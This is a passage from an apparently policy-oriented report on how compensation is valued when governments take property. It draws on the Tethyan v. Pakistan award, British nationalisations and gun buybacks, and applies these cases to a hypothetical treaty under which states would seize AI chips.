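Write f for the risk-free rate, p for the extra return investors demand for risk, and E(CFₜ) for the income expected in year t. Let Cₜ be that income after a deduction for every risk. The two methods are then

Conventional: PV = Σ E(CFₜ) / (1 + f + p)ᵗ

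Modern: PV = Σ Cₜ / (1 + f)ᵗ

They give the same answer whenever

Cₜ = E(CFₜ) × [(1 + f) / (1 + f + p)]ᵗ

With f at 3% and p at 9%, the bracket raised to the power of 40 is about 0.035. A valuer who discounts at 12% is treating a risky $100 in year 40 as worth the same as a guaranteed $3.50 that year. Davis thought this was far too large a reduction for copper. Pakistan's experts calculated that his own deductions were equivalent to adding only 1.2 percentage points to the risk-free rate, which they considered far too little.

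In principle, both methods estimate the same market value, but in this case their results were billions of dollars apart. Davis updated the owners' conventional study to November 2011 and got $3.02 billion for Tethyan's share. FTI Consulting's *The ‘Modern’ DCF Valuation Approach* (2024) examines whether the newer method has any real benefits over the standard one. The newer method's main advantage is that each assumption is visible, so the arbitrators could change the chance of closure without changing the assumed gold price. Its weakness is that the valuation leaves out any risk the valuer forgets.

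### How the method relates to option pricing

Palomino and Duquesne (2020) explain the logic in *A new paradigm for damage claim valuation* with a contract that obliges its holder to buy an ounce of gold next year for €2,000. Gold costs €2,000 this year and will cost either €2,600 or €1,800 next year, so the holder will gain €600 or lose €200.

Anyone could produce the same result by borrowing €2,000 without interest, buying an ounce now and selling it next year. That costs nothing up front, so the contract is worth nothing today. A conventional valuer who thought the two prices equally likely would expect an average gain of €200, and so would give the contract a positive value at any ordinary discount rate.

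The same reasoning can price an option. A holder who may walk away if gold falls will receive €600 if it rises and nothing if it falls. An investor can match those payments by buying three-quarters of an ounce for €1,500, using €1,350 of borrowed money. If gold rises, the holding is worth €1,950, which leaves €600 after repaying the loan. If gold falls, it is worth €1,350, which just repays the loan. The investor needs €150 of their own money to do this, so the option is worth €150, and calculating that value requires no forecast of whether gold will rise.

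A mine contains many such options, because its managers can expand it, slow it down or close it as prices change. Economists call these real options, and Palomino and Duquesne trace their use in valuation to 1985 work by Brennan and Schwartz. Brattle Group, the consultancy that worked with Davis, describes modern DCF as a real-options approach in *Valuation of copper-gold mining project*. The options enter in Davis's third step, where the simulated managers can react to bad prices instead of following a fixed plan.

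Tethyan claimed option value as part of the mine's price, not as a separate loss. It argued that a buyer would have paid for flexibility, and the arbitrators accepted a model that included it. This argument is easier to defend than the pepper company's claim for "retention value", because no price ceiling stopped a buyer of Reko Diq from paying for the right to expand the mine. A chip owner who wants option value should therefore show that the market price already included it before the taking.

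### Pakistan's objections

Pakistan argued that DCF should not be used to value a business with no record of profit. It said that only one exploration project in 10,000 becomes a productive mine, and that 10% to 15% fail even after a good feasibility study. The arbitrators replied that no fixed rule excludes new projects. They asked whether the mine would have opened and made a profit, and whether they could estimate that profit with reasonable confidence. A "fundamental uncertainty" on the first question would rule out DCF, while smaller doubts would only reduce the sum.

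The arbitrators were satisfied that the mine would have opened. Tethyan's owners ran large copper and gold mines elsewhere, had spent years on detailed studies and were ready to contribute more than $2 billion of their own money. Provincial officials had also said at the time that the deposit would be very lucrative. Tethyan had not yet agreed royalties with the government or found lenders, but the arbitrators thought it would have done both. Tethyan still had to prove its loss even though Pakistan had stopped the project, but the arbitrators accepted that a state's breach might sometimes justify requiring less proof on a particular point.

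Pakistan also objected that no investment tribunal had ever used modern DCF. The arbitrators answered that tribunals had once rejected conventional DCF too. They said their task was to estimate what a real buyer would have paid, whichever method an expert might consider best. They relied heavily on a 2012 letter in which a committee of Canadian mining valuers called modern DCF a recognised method that might suit mines with very long lives.

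That letter is fairly weak evidence of what buyers did. Davis could name only one mining deal that had used the method, and Antofagasta and Barrick had not used it in their own transactions. If the test is what a buyer would have done, the conventional figure of $3.02 billion may well be the better answer. The arbitrators gave it less weight because the study behind it was meant to help the owners decide whether to build, and Tethyan's witnesses said they had deliberately used cautious prices in it.

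The most expensive disagreement was about future prices. Using analysts' forecasts for gold alone would have cut Davis's valuation from $8.49 billion to $0.89 billion. Using their forecasts for copper and oil as well would have cut it to minus $1.23 billion. The arbitrators thought Davis's approach was sound but that a buyer would also have looked at the forecasts, particularly since market prices covered at most ten of the 56 years. They deducted $2.43 billion, exactly a quarter of the gap between $8.49 billion and minus $1.23 billion. Justice Black's criticism of the 15-cent pepper award applies here too.

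Pakistan considered a discount rate near 3% absurd for a mine in Balochistan, where political violence was a serious threat. Its experts wanted a rate that reflected the high interest Pakistan paid on its own debt. The arbitrators thought such a rate would count some risks twice, since Davis had already deducted for them. But they agreed that he had set the chance of closure too low.

Finally, Pakistan said the claim was out of all proportion to the money spent. It offered a valuation based on what Antofagasta and Barrick had paid for Tethyan in 2006, adjusted for later changes. The arbitrators rejected this because the estimated resources had nearly doubled by 2009 and the owners had since shown how to mine them. Successful exploration removes doubt and can add much more value than it costs. But most exploration fails, and an owner who receives the full value of a success has also been paid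 for taking that risk.

### A landfill that never opened

Metalclad, an American company, built a hazardous-waste landfill in the Mexican municipality of Guadalcázar. The federal government had given it permits, and it finished construction in March 1995. That December, 13 months after the company applied for a construction permit, the municipality refused it. Nobody had told the company about the town council meeting where the decision was made, according to Dhooge (2015) in *The North American Free Trade Agreement and the Environment*.

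Metalclad valued its landfill at about $90 million using a DCF calculation, or at $20 million to $25 million based on its actual spending. It also asked for another $20 million to $25 million for harm to its other business, but the ICSID tribunal (2000) refused because many things could have lowered the company's share price. The tribunal also rejected the DCF valuation because the landfill had never operated, so any award based on future profits would be "wholly speculative". It instead awarded about $16.7 million, which was the amount Metalclad had invested minus some deductions.

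Tethyan recovered many times its costs although it had not begun to build, while Metalclad recovered roughly its costs for a finished site. What they sold explains part of the difference. Copper and gold have world prices, and a mine can sell all it produces at those prices. A landfill has to win customers nearby, at prices that depend on local rivals and regulation. In *Gold Reserve v. Venezuela* (2014), another case about a mine that had never operated, the tribunal accepted DCF partly because gold is a commodity. But the legal approach had also changed between 2000 and 2019, and the Metalclad tribunal might not have awarded compensation for Reko Diq's lost profits.

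The World Bank's 1992 guidelines are closer to *Metalclad*, since they recommend DCF value only for going concerns with a proven record of profit. Reko Diq had no such record, so under the guidelines Tethyan would probably have received only replacement value, meaning the cost of repeating its drilling and studies. However, the guidelines do not bind arbitrators or forbid more generous awards. Under the key clause, reproduced in the legal database Trans-Lex, a state's valuation "will be deemed reasonable" if it follows this scheme, but the clause does not imply that other standards are invalid. The preamble calls the guidelines "not ultimate standards".

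A treaty on AI chips could make the same scheme binding. Officials could more easily check whether a data centre had made a profit than predict whether it would. The drawback is that a company that had just completed its first profitable year might receive several times as much as an almost identical one that was a month short of it.

### The dispute over large awards

*Dealing with Uncertainty*, by the sustainable development think tank IISD, blames discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation for inflated damages and asks why arbitrators compensated an exploration project as if it were a working mine. Boué's *How a World Bank tribunal is plundering Pakistan* also attacks awards for "paper projects" with no record of profit.

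These critics are right that the award depended almost entirely on the forecast, but a DCF valuation does subtract the cost of building the mine. Tethyan was paid for the right to build a profitable mine, and such rights do sell for more than their owners spent on them. The valuation's sensitivity to the price of gold is a better objection. The method can yield $8.5 billion or a negative value depending on which respectable source of prices the valuer chooses, which leaves arbitrators a great deal of room to pick a number.

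Arbitrators also disagree with each other. Devas Multimedia planned to deliver services in India by satellite, but the government cancelled its access to the radio spectrum it needed. In a PCA arbitration over the cancellation, the majority used DCF to value the company. One arbitrator dissented, questioning the majority's views on the technology, the growth of the market and the licences Devas still needed. An AI company would face doubts much more like these than doubts about the price of copper.

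The experts and lawyers in this debate often have a professional stake in it. In 2017 Pakistan tried to remove one of the Tethyan arbitrators, partly because he was acting as counsel in another case where modern DCF was also at issue. GAR's *Fear of the unknown* reports that the attempt failed. Caldwell, Lawrence and Fortino continue the case for option methods in *Beyond DCF* (2025), a chapter on the limits of ordinary DCF when managers can change their plans. All three work at Brattle, the firm that helped Davis.

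### Three owners of AI hardware

In *Rusoro v. Venezuela* (2016), which the Tethyan arbitrators discussed at length, the tribunal listed the conditions under which DCF works well. The business should have a financial record and a plan written before the dispute. It should be possible to predict its prices, its financing and the effect of regulation, and to calculate a sensible discount rate. A business doesn't have to meet every condition, but most AI companies would have trouble showing that the effect of regulation is predictable. The Rusoro tribunal refused to use DCF partly because Venezuela was tightening its regulation of gold mining unpredictably and partly because the taking came when the gold price was near a historic peak.

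**A cloud company with signed rental contracts** has the best claim to lost profits. The UN's International Law Commission, whose commentary the Tethyan arbitrators quoted, notes that tribunals have normally awarded lost profits based on contracts or a long history of dealings. A contract also fixes a price for later years, as the futures market did for copper.

Take the invented chip from the first section, and suppose a customer has signed for two years at $10,000 a year after costs. There is a 5% chance each year that the customer fails and the chip stands idle until the contract would have ended. For the third year, customers would today agree to pay only $6,000. With a risk-free rate of 4%, the modern method gives

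9,500 / 1.04 + 9,025 / 1.04² + 6,000 / 1.04³ ≈ $22,800

The conventional calculation, with $10,000 every year and a 10% discount rate, gave $24,900. Most of the value now comes from a signed contract, and the parties can argue separately about whether 5% is a fair estimate of the customer's risk of failure. They might disagree most about that estimate if the customer is an AI developer that needs new investment to pay its rent. The company could claim the full sum only if it could not buy replacement chips and keep the customer.

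**A new data centre with no contracts** looks more like Metalclad's landfill. Its owner can strengthen the claim by pointing to similar sites. In *Vivendi v. Argentina* (2007), the tribunal said that a claimant without a record might rely on profits it or others had made in similar circumstances. A large cloud company could show the accounts of a dozen older data centres, which a start-up could not do. Local opposition might also defeat the claim. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), the tribunal refused to value a silver mine by DCF, mainly because the company was unlikely to win over nearby communities. Some data centres face similar resistance.

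An award based on cost would hurt the owner of a finished data centre less than it would have hurt Tethyan. Tethyan had spent only a small fraction of what the mine would cost, and most of the value lay in the ore. The data centre's owner has already paid market prices for the building and the chips, so it has much less reason to expect profits worth 17 times its spending.

**A developer whose value lies in future models** would find it hardest to use DCF. It would have to show what a model that does not yet exist could do, what customers would pay for it and how soon a rival would match it. Several developers might each forecast that they would lead the market, but they could not all be right. The government could also argue that it would have restricted such models anyway because they were dangerous. If the developer had never made a profit, under the 1992 guidelines it would get only liquidation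 value, which may be very little for a company that rents its chips.

The developer's best evidence would be what investors had recently paid for its shares. In *Crystallex v. Venezuela* (2016), the tribunal valued an unbuilt gold mine partly from the company's stock price. In *Khan Resources v. Mongolia* (2015), the tribunal rejected DCF as too speculative and relied on offers for the mine and the company's shares. A share price includes what investors would pay for a small chance of enormous success, so it is a practical way to measure option value without forecasting the models. But it also includes the value of the staff, existing models and brand, which the developer would keep, so the developer would have to show how much of the price depended on the chips it could no longer use.

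## British nationalizations: when less than market value is enough

American judges and international arbitrators disagree about how to measure an owner's loss, but they usually aim to award the property's full value. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and most other European countries, lets a government pay less than market value for a sufficiently good public reason. Britain has nationalised shipyards, aircraft makers and a bank under this rule, on terms Parliament wrote in advance.

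### The reasonable-relation standard

Article 1 of the Convention's first protocol protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. A state may take property in the public interest and under conditions set by law, but the text does not mention compensation. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the article as including a duty to pay, because the right would otherwise protect very little.

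*James and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986) concerned an estate of about 2,000 houses that the Westminster family had developed in Belgravia, in central London. Under the Leasehold Reform Act 1967, tenants with long leases at low rents could buy the freehold (outright ownership of the house and its land) even if the landlord did not want to sell. The family's trustees complained about 80 such purchases. Parliament had decided that the tenants had a "moral entitlement" to own their homes, and the Court found no violation of the trustees' rights.

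The European Court of Human Rights held that a state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value, but that economic reform or greater social justice may justify paying less than full market value. The Court will accept a legislature's choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". A state may pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances, such as those of German reunification. The test is still in use. The High Court discussed it in *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State* (2025), a dispute over newer leasehold reforms.

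Unlike the Convention, the American market-value rule does not let the government pay less because its aim is important. A government that took chips to prevent a catastrophe would have a very strong aim under the Convention. That aim explains why the government takes the chips, but not why their owners should bear more of the cost than other taxpayers. In *James* the aim explained both, because Parliament thought the tenants already had a moral claim to part of what the landlord owned.

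### An imagined share price

The Labour Party took office after the election of 28 February 1974, having promised to nationalise the aircraft and shipbuilding industries. Two bills lapsed before Parliament passed the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977, which listed 31 companies. The government bought their shares at the average price over a reference period that ran from 1 September 1973 to election day. The shares changed hands in April and July 1977, more than three years after that period ended. Former owners of seven businesses brought *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1986.

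Almost none of the seven businesses' shares had a stock-exchange price, so valuers had to imagine one. For a profitable company they usually calculated

Value = yearly profit after tax × price/earnings ratio of similar listed companies

and then checked the result against the company's assets and dividends. British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) had made £3.3 million after tax in 1972. The government's accountants suggested a value of £31 million to £35 million, or about ten times that profit. But BAC's pre-tax profit then rose from £6.6 million in 1972 to £39.9 million in 1976.

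The formula counted later growth only if a prudent investor could have foreseen it during the reference period. BAC's owners and the government argued about this for two years. The government offered about £51 million in November 1978 and £81 million a month later, then paid £95 million in 1980. Both sides were by then applying much the same rule, so the large increase shows how open a hypothetical price is to bargaining.

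If a business made up a large part of a listed parent company, the valuers could work back from the parent's share price, as they did for the warship builders Vosper Thornycroft and Yarrow Shipbuilders. The table compares what six sets of owners received with their own estimates of value at the transfer. The profits are for the last full financial year before each transfer.

| Company | Pre-tax profit before March 1974 | Pre-tax profit before transfer | Paid | Owners' value at transfer | Share paid |
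|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | £13.7m | £39.9m | £95m | £350m | 27% |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £1.7m | £5.5m | £5.3m | £37.7m | 14% |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £3.0m | £3.1m | £6.0m | £16.0m | 38% |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £2.2m | £3.7m | £14.45m | £25.0m | 58% |
| Hall Russell | £0.5m | £0.8m | £1.5m | £3.5m | 43% |
| Brooke Marine | £0.4m | £0.9m | £1.8m | £5.0m | 36% |

The owners commissioned these valuations, which are probably somewhat high. BAC's figure includes about £75 million for a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays to acquire a whole company rather than a few shares. The government did not dispute the estimates in detail because it considered the value at the time of transfer irrelevant.

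Even so, some of the payments look low. Vosper Thornycroft's owners received about as much as the company had earned before tax in its last eight months. In 1973 and 1974, Brooke Marine discussed a sale to either of two competitors for £2.5 million to £3 million, until the prospect of nationalisation ended the talks. That range is the closest figure to an actual price from around the reference period, and it is well above the £1.8 million that Brooke Marine's owners received.

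### Why the Court accepted the terms

The judges held by thirteen votes to five that Britain could ignore the companies' growth after February 1974. They thought a government that nationalises a whole industry needs one formula, fixed in advance. An early valuation date also kept the effect of the nationalisation plans out of the share price, much as the American no-scheme rule would.

The Court added that nobody could have known in 1974 whether an early date would help or hurt the owners. The main index of industrial shares averaged 316.5 in February 1974, fell to 160.1 that December and recovered to 443.1 by July 1977. Investors had traded shares based on the announced terms. In 1980, a Conservative government called those terms "grossly unfair to some of the companies" but kept them because changing them would have been unjust to people who had already sold.

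The judges also saw a rough symmetry, since the public gained if a company grew and lost if it declined. But the public could avoid the worst losses while keeping all the gains, which weakens this argument. When a shipbuilder called Drypool became insolvent, the government dropped it from the bill, and the Act allowed ministers to remove other insolvent companies later. The Court thought Drypool's exclusion did not matter much.

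The Court rejected the owners' other complaints about the amount by seventeen votes to one. Britain did not have to pay a control premium, because a nationalisation is not a takeover bid and it was doubtful that anyone would have bought such large holdings. It also did not have to adjust for inflation, because shareholders could draw limited dividends until the transfer and the compensation earned interest after that.

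The five dissenters accepted the formula and even the use of an early date. They objected that Parliament's delays had added about eighteen months to the gap and that the Act contained no way to adjust for it. Officials could have compared each company's book value and cash at the two dates. The dissenters thought the results for Vosper Thornycroft, Brooke Marine and the engine maker Kincaid were disproportionate. They also complained that the majority had left a vast range between confiscation and reasonable payment "completely undefined".

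The dissenters have the better argument on this point. A government can announce an adjustment in advance with the rest of the formula, so adjusting need not make the terms less certain. One dissenter, Louis-Edmond Pettiti, noted that France's Constitutional Council had insisted on correcting a similar weakness in a 1981 nationalization law.

### Northern Rock

The mortgage bank Northern Rock financed much of its lending by borrowing on the financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, its assets still exceeded its debts on paper, but it could not raise enough cash to pay what was due. The Bank of England began lending to it in September and had lent about £27 billion by the end of the year. The Treasury also gave guarantees covering about £29 billion. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008, when its shares were trading at 90 pence, giving it a market value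 of about £379 million.

Under the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, an independent valuer had to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support and would provide no more, apart from the Bank of England's ordinary market lending. A Treasury order also required the valuer to assume that Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern and was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. The valuer concluded that the shares were worth nothing. City A.M.'s *Northern Rock shareholders lose legal fight* reported that the shareholders received no payment.

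A hypothetical bank shows how such assumptions can decide the result. It owns mortgages worth £105 billion and owes £100 billion. If it can wait for its borrowers to repay, the shareholders' stake is worth £5 billion. If its lenders want their money at once and it can sell the same mortgages for only 94% of their value, it raises £98.7 billion and the shareholders get nothing.

The shareholders, including the investment fund SRM Global, took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. They argued that the government expected to recover its loans, was charging high interest and hoped to resell the bank at a profit. They said that someone who saves a perishable asset may deserve a reward, but not the asset itself. They also pointed out that the government had later rescued Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS without leaving those banks' shareholders with nothing. They wanted the valuer to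 be free to decide how much the public support mattered.

In *Grainger and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously dismissed the Northern Rock shareholders' complaint as manifestly ill-founded. The state had no duty to lend to the bank, so the shareholders had no right to the value that the state's loans had created. Paying them for that value might also encourage other banks to take risks and rely on a rescue. English judges had reached the same result in *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commissioners* (2009). According to Maitland Chambers' summary, the Court of Appeal held that the valuation assumptions put shareholders where they would have been without the emergency loans, and that the scheme was "not a charade".

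The assumption about state support is fairly easy to defend, because both private rescue proposals depended on continued public money, so the share price almost certainly reflected some hope of more help. The assumption that the bank was already in administration is harder to justify. If Northern Rock was bound to fail without support, an independent valuer could have reached that conclusion unaided. The Strasbourg judges replied that the valuer could still count the bank's assets, but they did not explain why the government needed to decide for the valuer whether the bank would have failed.

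The Court also treated very different shareholders alike. SRM Global bought its shares between September 2007 and February 2008, when the bank's troubles were public. Many of the 150,000 small shareholders had acquired theirs as employees or when the bank stopped being a customer-owned building society in 1997. An article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, *right property and bank nationalizations*, argues that the Court deferred completely to the state and should have considered how much more the loss might hurt individuals.

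### Assumptions for AI hardware

A legislature implementing a chip treaty could give its valuers similar instructions. The British cases suggest specifying at least the valuation date, which uses of a chip to treat as lawful, and how to account for public subsidy.

An early valuation date would usually help chip owners, although it hurt the owners of BAC. Suppose the invented chip from the first section had a used price of $19,000 a year before the government took it and $12,000 on the day it was taken. An owner paid the earlier price would gain $7,000 and also keep the rent the chip earned that year. Parliament could prevent this by announcing a deduction of, say, 3% for every month the owner kept the chip, compounded, which would reduce the payment to about $13,200. But if the government took shares in a fast-growing AI company instead of its chips, an early date could underpay the shareholders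 as badly as it underpaid BAC's owners in 1977.

Owners might also move assets between the valuation date and the transfer. Under the 1977 Act, the government could recover assets that a company had transferred, and it deducted £19.7 million from BAC's compensation because of dividends that ministers had not approved. A chip law might need similar rules to stop a company from selling its best chips or moving its rental contracts to a sister company.

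The valuers' assumption about which uses are lawful could matter even more. In the first section's example of a training ban, the chip's expected rent is worth about $24,900 if valuers assume no ban exists, but about $14,900 if they assume the ban is already in force. Under the second assumption, the government would not pay for the $10,000 loss, even though its own treaty caused it.

*Grainger* only partly supports that assumption. The state had created the value that Northern Rock's shareholders wanted to keep, whereas a cloud company's income from AI training comes mostly from private customers. As with export controls, the government would have a better case if the ban were long-standing. If valuers had to assume that a chip had no lawful use, the payment would probably fall to scrap value, which the Court might accept only in exceptional circumstances.

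Parliament has treated subsidies in opposite ways. Officials made no adjustment for public grants when they set compensation under the 1977 Act, but the 2008 Act removed the effect of state support from the price. If cheap public electricity accounted for $2,000 of the invented chip's yearly rent, a valuer who assumed it was withdrawn would value that rent at $19,900 instead of $24,900. That 20% cut could eliminate the entire stake of an owner with large debts. A company with a $100 million cluster and $85 million in loans has $15 million of its own money in it. If the assumption reduces the cluster's value to $80 million, the company gets nothing and its lenders lose $5 million.

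The argument for leaving a subsidy out of a valuation is strongest when the state could have ended the subsidy at any time, as with the emergency loans to Northern Rock. If a company had a ten-year contract for cheap power, a buyer would have paid for that contract, so ignoring it would be much harder to defend.

A government might avoid valuing clusters by ordering owners to sell them to an approved buyer. The British government ordered the owners of Upp, a broadband company, to sell it. The owners said buyers had offered less than fair market value because they knew the sale was compulsory. According to the Court of Appeal's *L1T FM Holdings* (2025), the court below had held that the Convention entitled the owners to nothing beyond the sale proceeds, and they appealed on that point. Forced sales of chips could hurt owners even more if many clusters reached the market in the same few months.

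### Who sets the price

A government that sets a valuer's assumptions can largely determine the valuation and still call it independent. BAC's owners could have gone to an arbitration tribunal, but the tribunal had to apply the statutory formula and could not hear arguments that the formula was unfair. The government had rejected a House of Lords amendment that would have let the tribunal award "fair compensation" where the formula did not provide it.

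The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg treats compensation as part of the decision to nationalise, and considers elected legislatures better placed than judges to make such decisions. Judges still check whether the assumptions have a reasonable basis and whether the payment is reasonably related to value. That check would rule out an arbitrary price, but it is weak, since a payment of 14% of the owners' estimate passed in *Lithgow*. Even if a British court found that an Act breached the Convention, it could only declare the Act incompatible, not strike it down, as the Institute for Government explains.

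American judges have more power, and in *Monongahela* the Supreme Court refused to follow Congress's instruction to ignore the lock's tolls. A chip treaty that let each country choose its own assumptions could therefore produce very different payments for identical chips.

Foreign owners may also receive more than domestic ones. In *Lithgow* the Court held that the Convention's reference to international law protects only foreigners, who usually have no vote on the laws that affect them. A foreign owner can try to claim under the stricter Hull formula or an investment treaty. In November 1986 Lord Harris of High Cross asked in Parliament whether other governments would now use *Lithgow* to underpay British investors (Hansard, 1986).

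The nationalisation of British Steel may test this difference. The government took the company from its Chinese owner, Jingye, in July 2026 under the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026. Members of Parliament had argued over what the valuer should consider. Hansard's *2nd Allocated Day* (2026) records proposals to include tariffs, carbon charges on imports and the cost of cleaning up pollution. Changes made in the House of Lords ensured that the valuer would consider environmental and safety liabilities, which can reduce a company's value.

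A minister told the Commons that a valuer would be appointed in the autumn and that compensation "could be nil", according to Hansard's *British Steel*. Jingye called the government's offer "virtually zero" and began consultations under an investment treaty, as Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reported. If the dispute reaches arbitration, the arbitrators might not accept the assumptions that British law requires the valuer to make. A foreign owner of a data centre in Britain could also seek arbitration if its investment treaty allowed it, but a British owner would have to rely on the Convention.

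## Gun buybacks and bans: price lists, and paying nothing

The British government could spend two years negotiating the price of British Aircraft Corporation because it had only 31 companies to value. A government that collected small chip clusters might have to pay thousands of universities, start-ups and individuals within months. The closest precedents are gun bans, in which governments bought large numbers of used, newly illegal guns, mostly at prices from a published list. In other cases, the US government has banned or destroyed private property without paying for it, and the courts have usually allowed this.

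### Three ways to price a gun

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and to buy them from their owners. Officials built a price list from advertisements in every gun magazine sold in Australia, importers' and wholesalers' recommended prices, and talks with leading retailers, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The list initially covered about 340 new and used guns, with values based on March 1996 prices. Every state was meant to use it, so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most.

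Britain banned handguns in 1997, after a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane. It gave owners a choice of three valuations, which the European Court of Human Rights described in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. The United Kingdom* (2000):

- Option A was a flat £150 for each large-calibre handgun.
- Option B was a list price, equal to the average retail price on 16 October 1996 less about 25% for normal depreciation. The government had announced its plans for a ban on that day.
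- Option C was the market value of the individual gun on or just before the same day.

Owners would choose whichever option paid them most, so the government overpaid for the cheapest pistols and saved nothing on the most expensive ones.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, after attacks on two mosques in Christchurch killed 51 people. The police hired the accounting firm KPMG to set a base price for each model from its market value just before the attacks. The police paid 95% of the base price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used gun that still worked well, and 25% for one that was broken or unsafe. Assessors put 58% of the guns in the top grade and 2% in the bottom one, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). Owners of rare or heavily modified guns could pay NZ$138 for a valuation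 by a panel of experts.

The British totals below come from written answers to Parliament. The number of guns is in Hansard for January 1999, the administrative cost is in Hansard for June 1999, and the compensation is in Hansard for December 1999.

| | Australia | Britain | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | about 640,000 | 162,198 | 61,332, some modified and kept |
| Adjustment for condition | Separate new and used values | About 25% off every list price | Three grades |
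| Compensation | A$304 million | about £90 million | about NZ$120 million (forecast) |
| Compensation per gun | A$475 | £555 | NZ$1,960 |
| Administration | A$57 million | £8.4 million | up to NZ$35 million |
| Administration per gun | A$89 | £52 | NZ$570 |

The averages somewhat overstate the price of a gun, because the totals also include payments for parts and accessories.

### Speed, disputes and bad forecasts

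Individual valuation was slow. Britain took an average of 21 weeks to pay claims under Options A and B, and 63 weeks under Option C. In January 1999, 15 months after the deadline for surrendering large-calibre handguns, about 16,500 Option C claims still had no offer. Hansard for April 1999 reports that the government still could not fully process about 250 claims, mainly because evidence of value was missing. Even the 21-week average for Options A and B is longer than the 120 days (about 17 weeks) that owners would have to move their chips under MIRI's draft treaty.

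New Zealand resolved most disagreements on the spot. An owner who disliked an offer could take the dispute to a second assessor, then the officer in charge, then the national operations centre, and finally a judge. The police increased 273 payments after owners handed in their items, partly because the price list grew from 314 guns to 454 while the scheme was running. The Office of the Auditor-General thought the police should have explained the appeal process more clearly.

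In a survey at New Zealand's collection events, 78% of respondents thought their payment was fair. The survey left out people who stayed away, some of whom may have thought the price was too low. About two-thirds of the Australian shooting association members who gave an opinion were satisfied with their payment.

Governments were bad at predicting what buybacks would cost. The Independent reported that Britain's first estimate of £24 million soon rose to at least £150 million. The estimate stood at £166 million in November 1997, according to Hansard, and the final cost was little more than half of that. Australian officials estimated that 1.5 million guns were covered but collected fewer than half that number. New Zealand's police thought their ban covered between 55,000 and 240,000 guns, so nobody can say whether owners handed in nearly all of them or only a quarter. A treaty body would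 have the same difficulty counting small chip clusters.

### Machine-gun parts and aircraft cannon

The Australian list covered complete guns of the newly banned types, but owners also brought in weapons that had been illegal for years, and dealers brought in spare parts by the tonne. Tasmania paid one dealer about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. The Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for 23 aircraft cannon from the Second World War, while Queensland paid about A$2,500 each for the same type. The Australian National Audit Office estimated that the states spent at least A$7.5 million on items outside the federal law, and Parliament had to pass a second law to cover them.

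South Australia and Western Australia paid only for the newly banned types. New Zealand let people without a valid licence hand in guns without being prosecuted, but did not pay them. KPMG had noticed that the parts of some guns could be worth more than the assembled gun, and allowed for the risk that owners would take these guns apart before claiming.

New Zealand also offered a cheaper alternative to buying guns back. An approved gunsmith could permanently modify some guns to comply with the new law, and the police paid up to NZ$300 towards the work. A chip programme could do something similar if technicians found a way to permanently stop chips from working together on large training runs. The owner would keep a less valuable chip, and the government would pay for the work and perhaps for the lost value.

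### Canada in 2026

Canada has banned about 2,500 types of gun since 2020 (Bronskill, 2026, *CP NewsAlert*). Owners who want compensation apply online and hand in their guns by appointment (Walker, 2026, *Federal ‘assault style’ gun buy-back program makes MB debut*). By late March 2026 the government had received 51,000 declarations. It had said at various times that it would pay for between 136,000 and 155,000 guns, according to *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson, 2026), an appeal from a gun owners' group that opposes the programme.

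The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in March to hear a challenge to the first of the bans. The government then extended its amnesty, due to end on 30 October, until 90 days after the ruling. But on 27 October the responsible minister said that the buyback was nearing its end (Dhaliwal 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). Owners who waited for the ruling may therefore get no payment if the challenge fails. Chip owners would probably also sue, and a government that wanted their cooperation could promise to keep its offer open until the courts had ruled.

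### Dealers: paid for stock, not for lost business

All three countries paid dealers for unsold stock, but at different prices. Suppose a dealer bought a gun for $400 and was advertising it for $600. Australia would have paid the retail price of $600. Britain would have paid cost plus 25%, or $500. New Zealand would have paid only the cost, $400, and only if the dealer could not return the gun to the supplier. New Zealand's rule gave dealers a reason to present stock as personal property, for which the police paid close to the retail price. About a fifth of dealers handed in personal items at public events before the police stopped them.

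Dealers also lost future sales. Ian Edgar, a British wholesaler, had made 30% of its sales from handguns and related products. It received £890,000 under the British schemes and argued that the government should also pay for the fall in the value of its business. In January 2000 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

The Court held that future income becomes a possession only when a business has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. Goodwill can be a possession, but Ian Edgar had measured its goodwill by its profits, so much of its claim was in effect for future income. The Court also classed the ban's effect on the business as a control on the use of property, which a state can often impose without paying compensation. Britain had tightened its gun laws repeatedly since 1920, so no dealer could count on being allowed to sell handguns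 indefinitely. The company still had its warehouse and the rest of its trade, and the 25% added to the cost of its stock already covered some lost profit.

Viking Arms, a distributor that specialised in revolvers, was one of twelve claimants in *Denimark Limited and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2000). It put its loss at £2 million of goodwill, £300,000 of useless equipment and £445,000 a year in profit. The goodwill figure equals about four and a half years of the lost profit, so awarding both would probably have compensated the company twice for some of the same income. Another company ran an indoor range that was too short for rifles and had no other obvious use.

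The judges unanimously rejected these claims too. In *Lithgow*, the Court had given Parliament leeway over how much to pay, and the judges now gave it the same leeway over which kinds of loss to pay for. Jack Straw, an opposition politician, had argued in Parliament that if the government paid every business harmed by a safety law, the cost would often prevent it from passing such laws.

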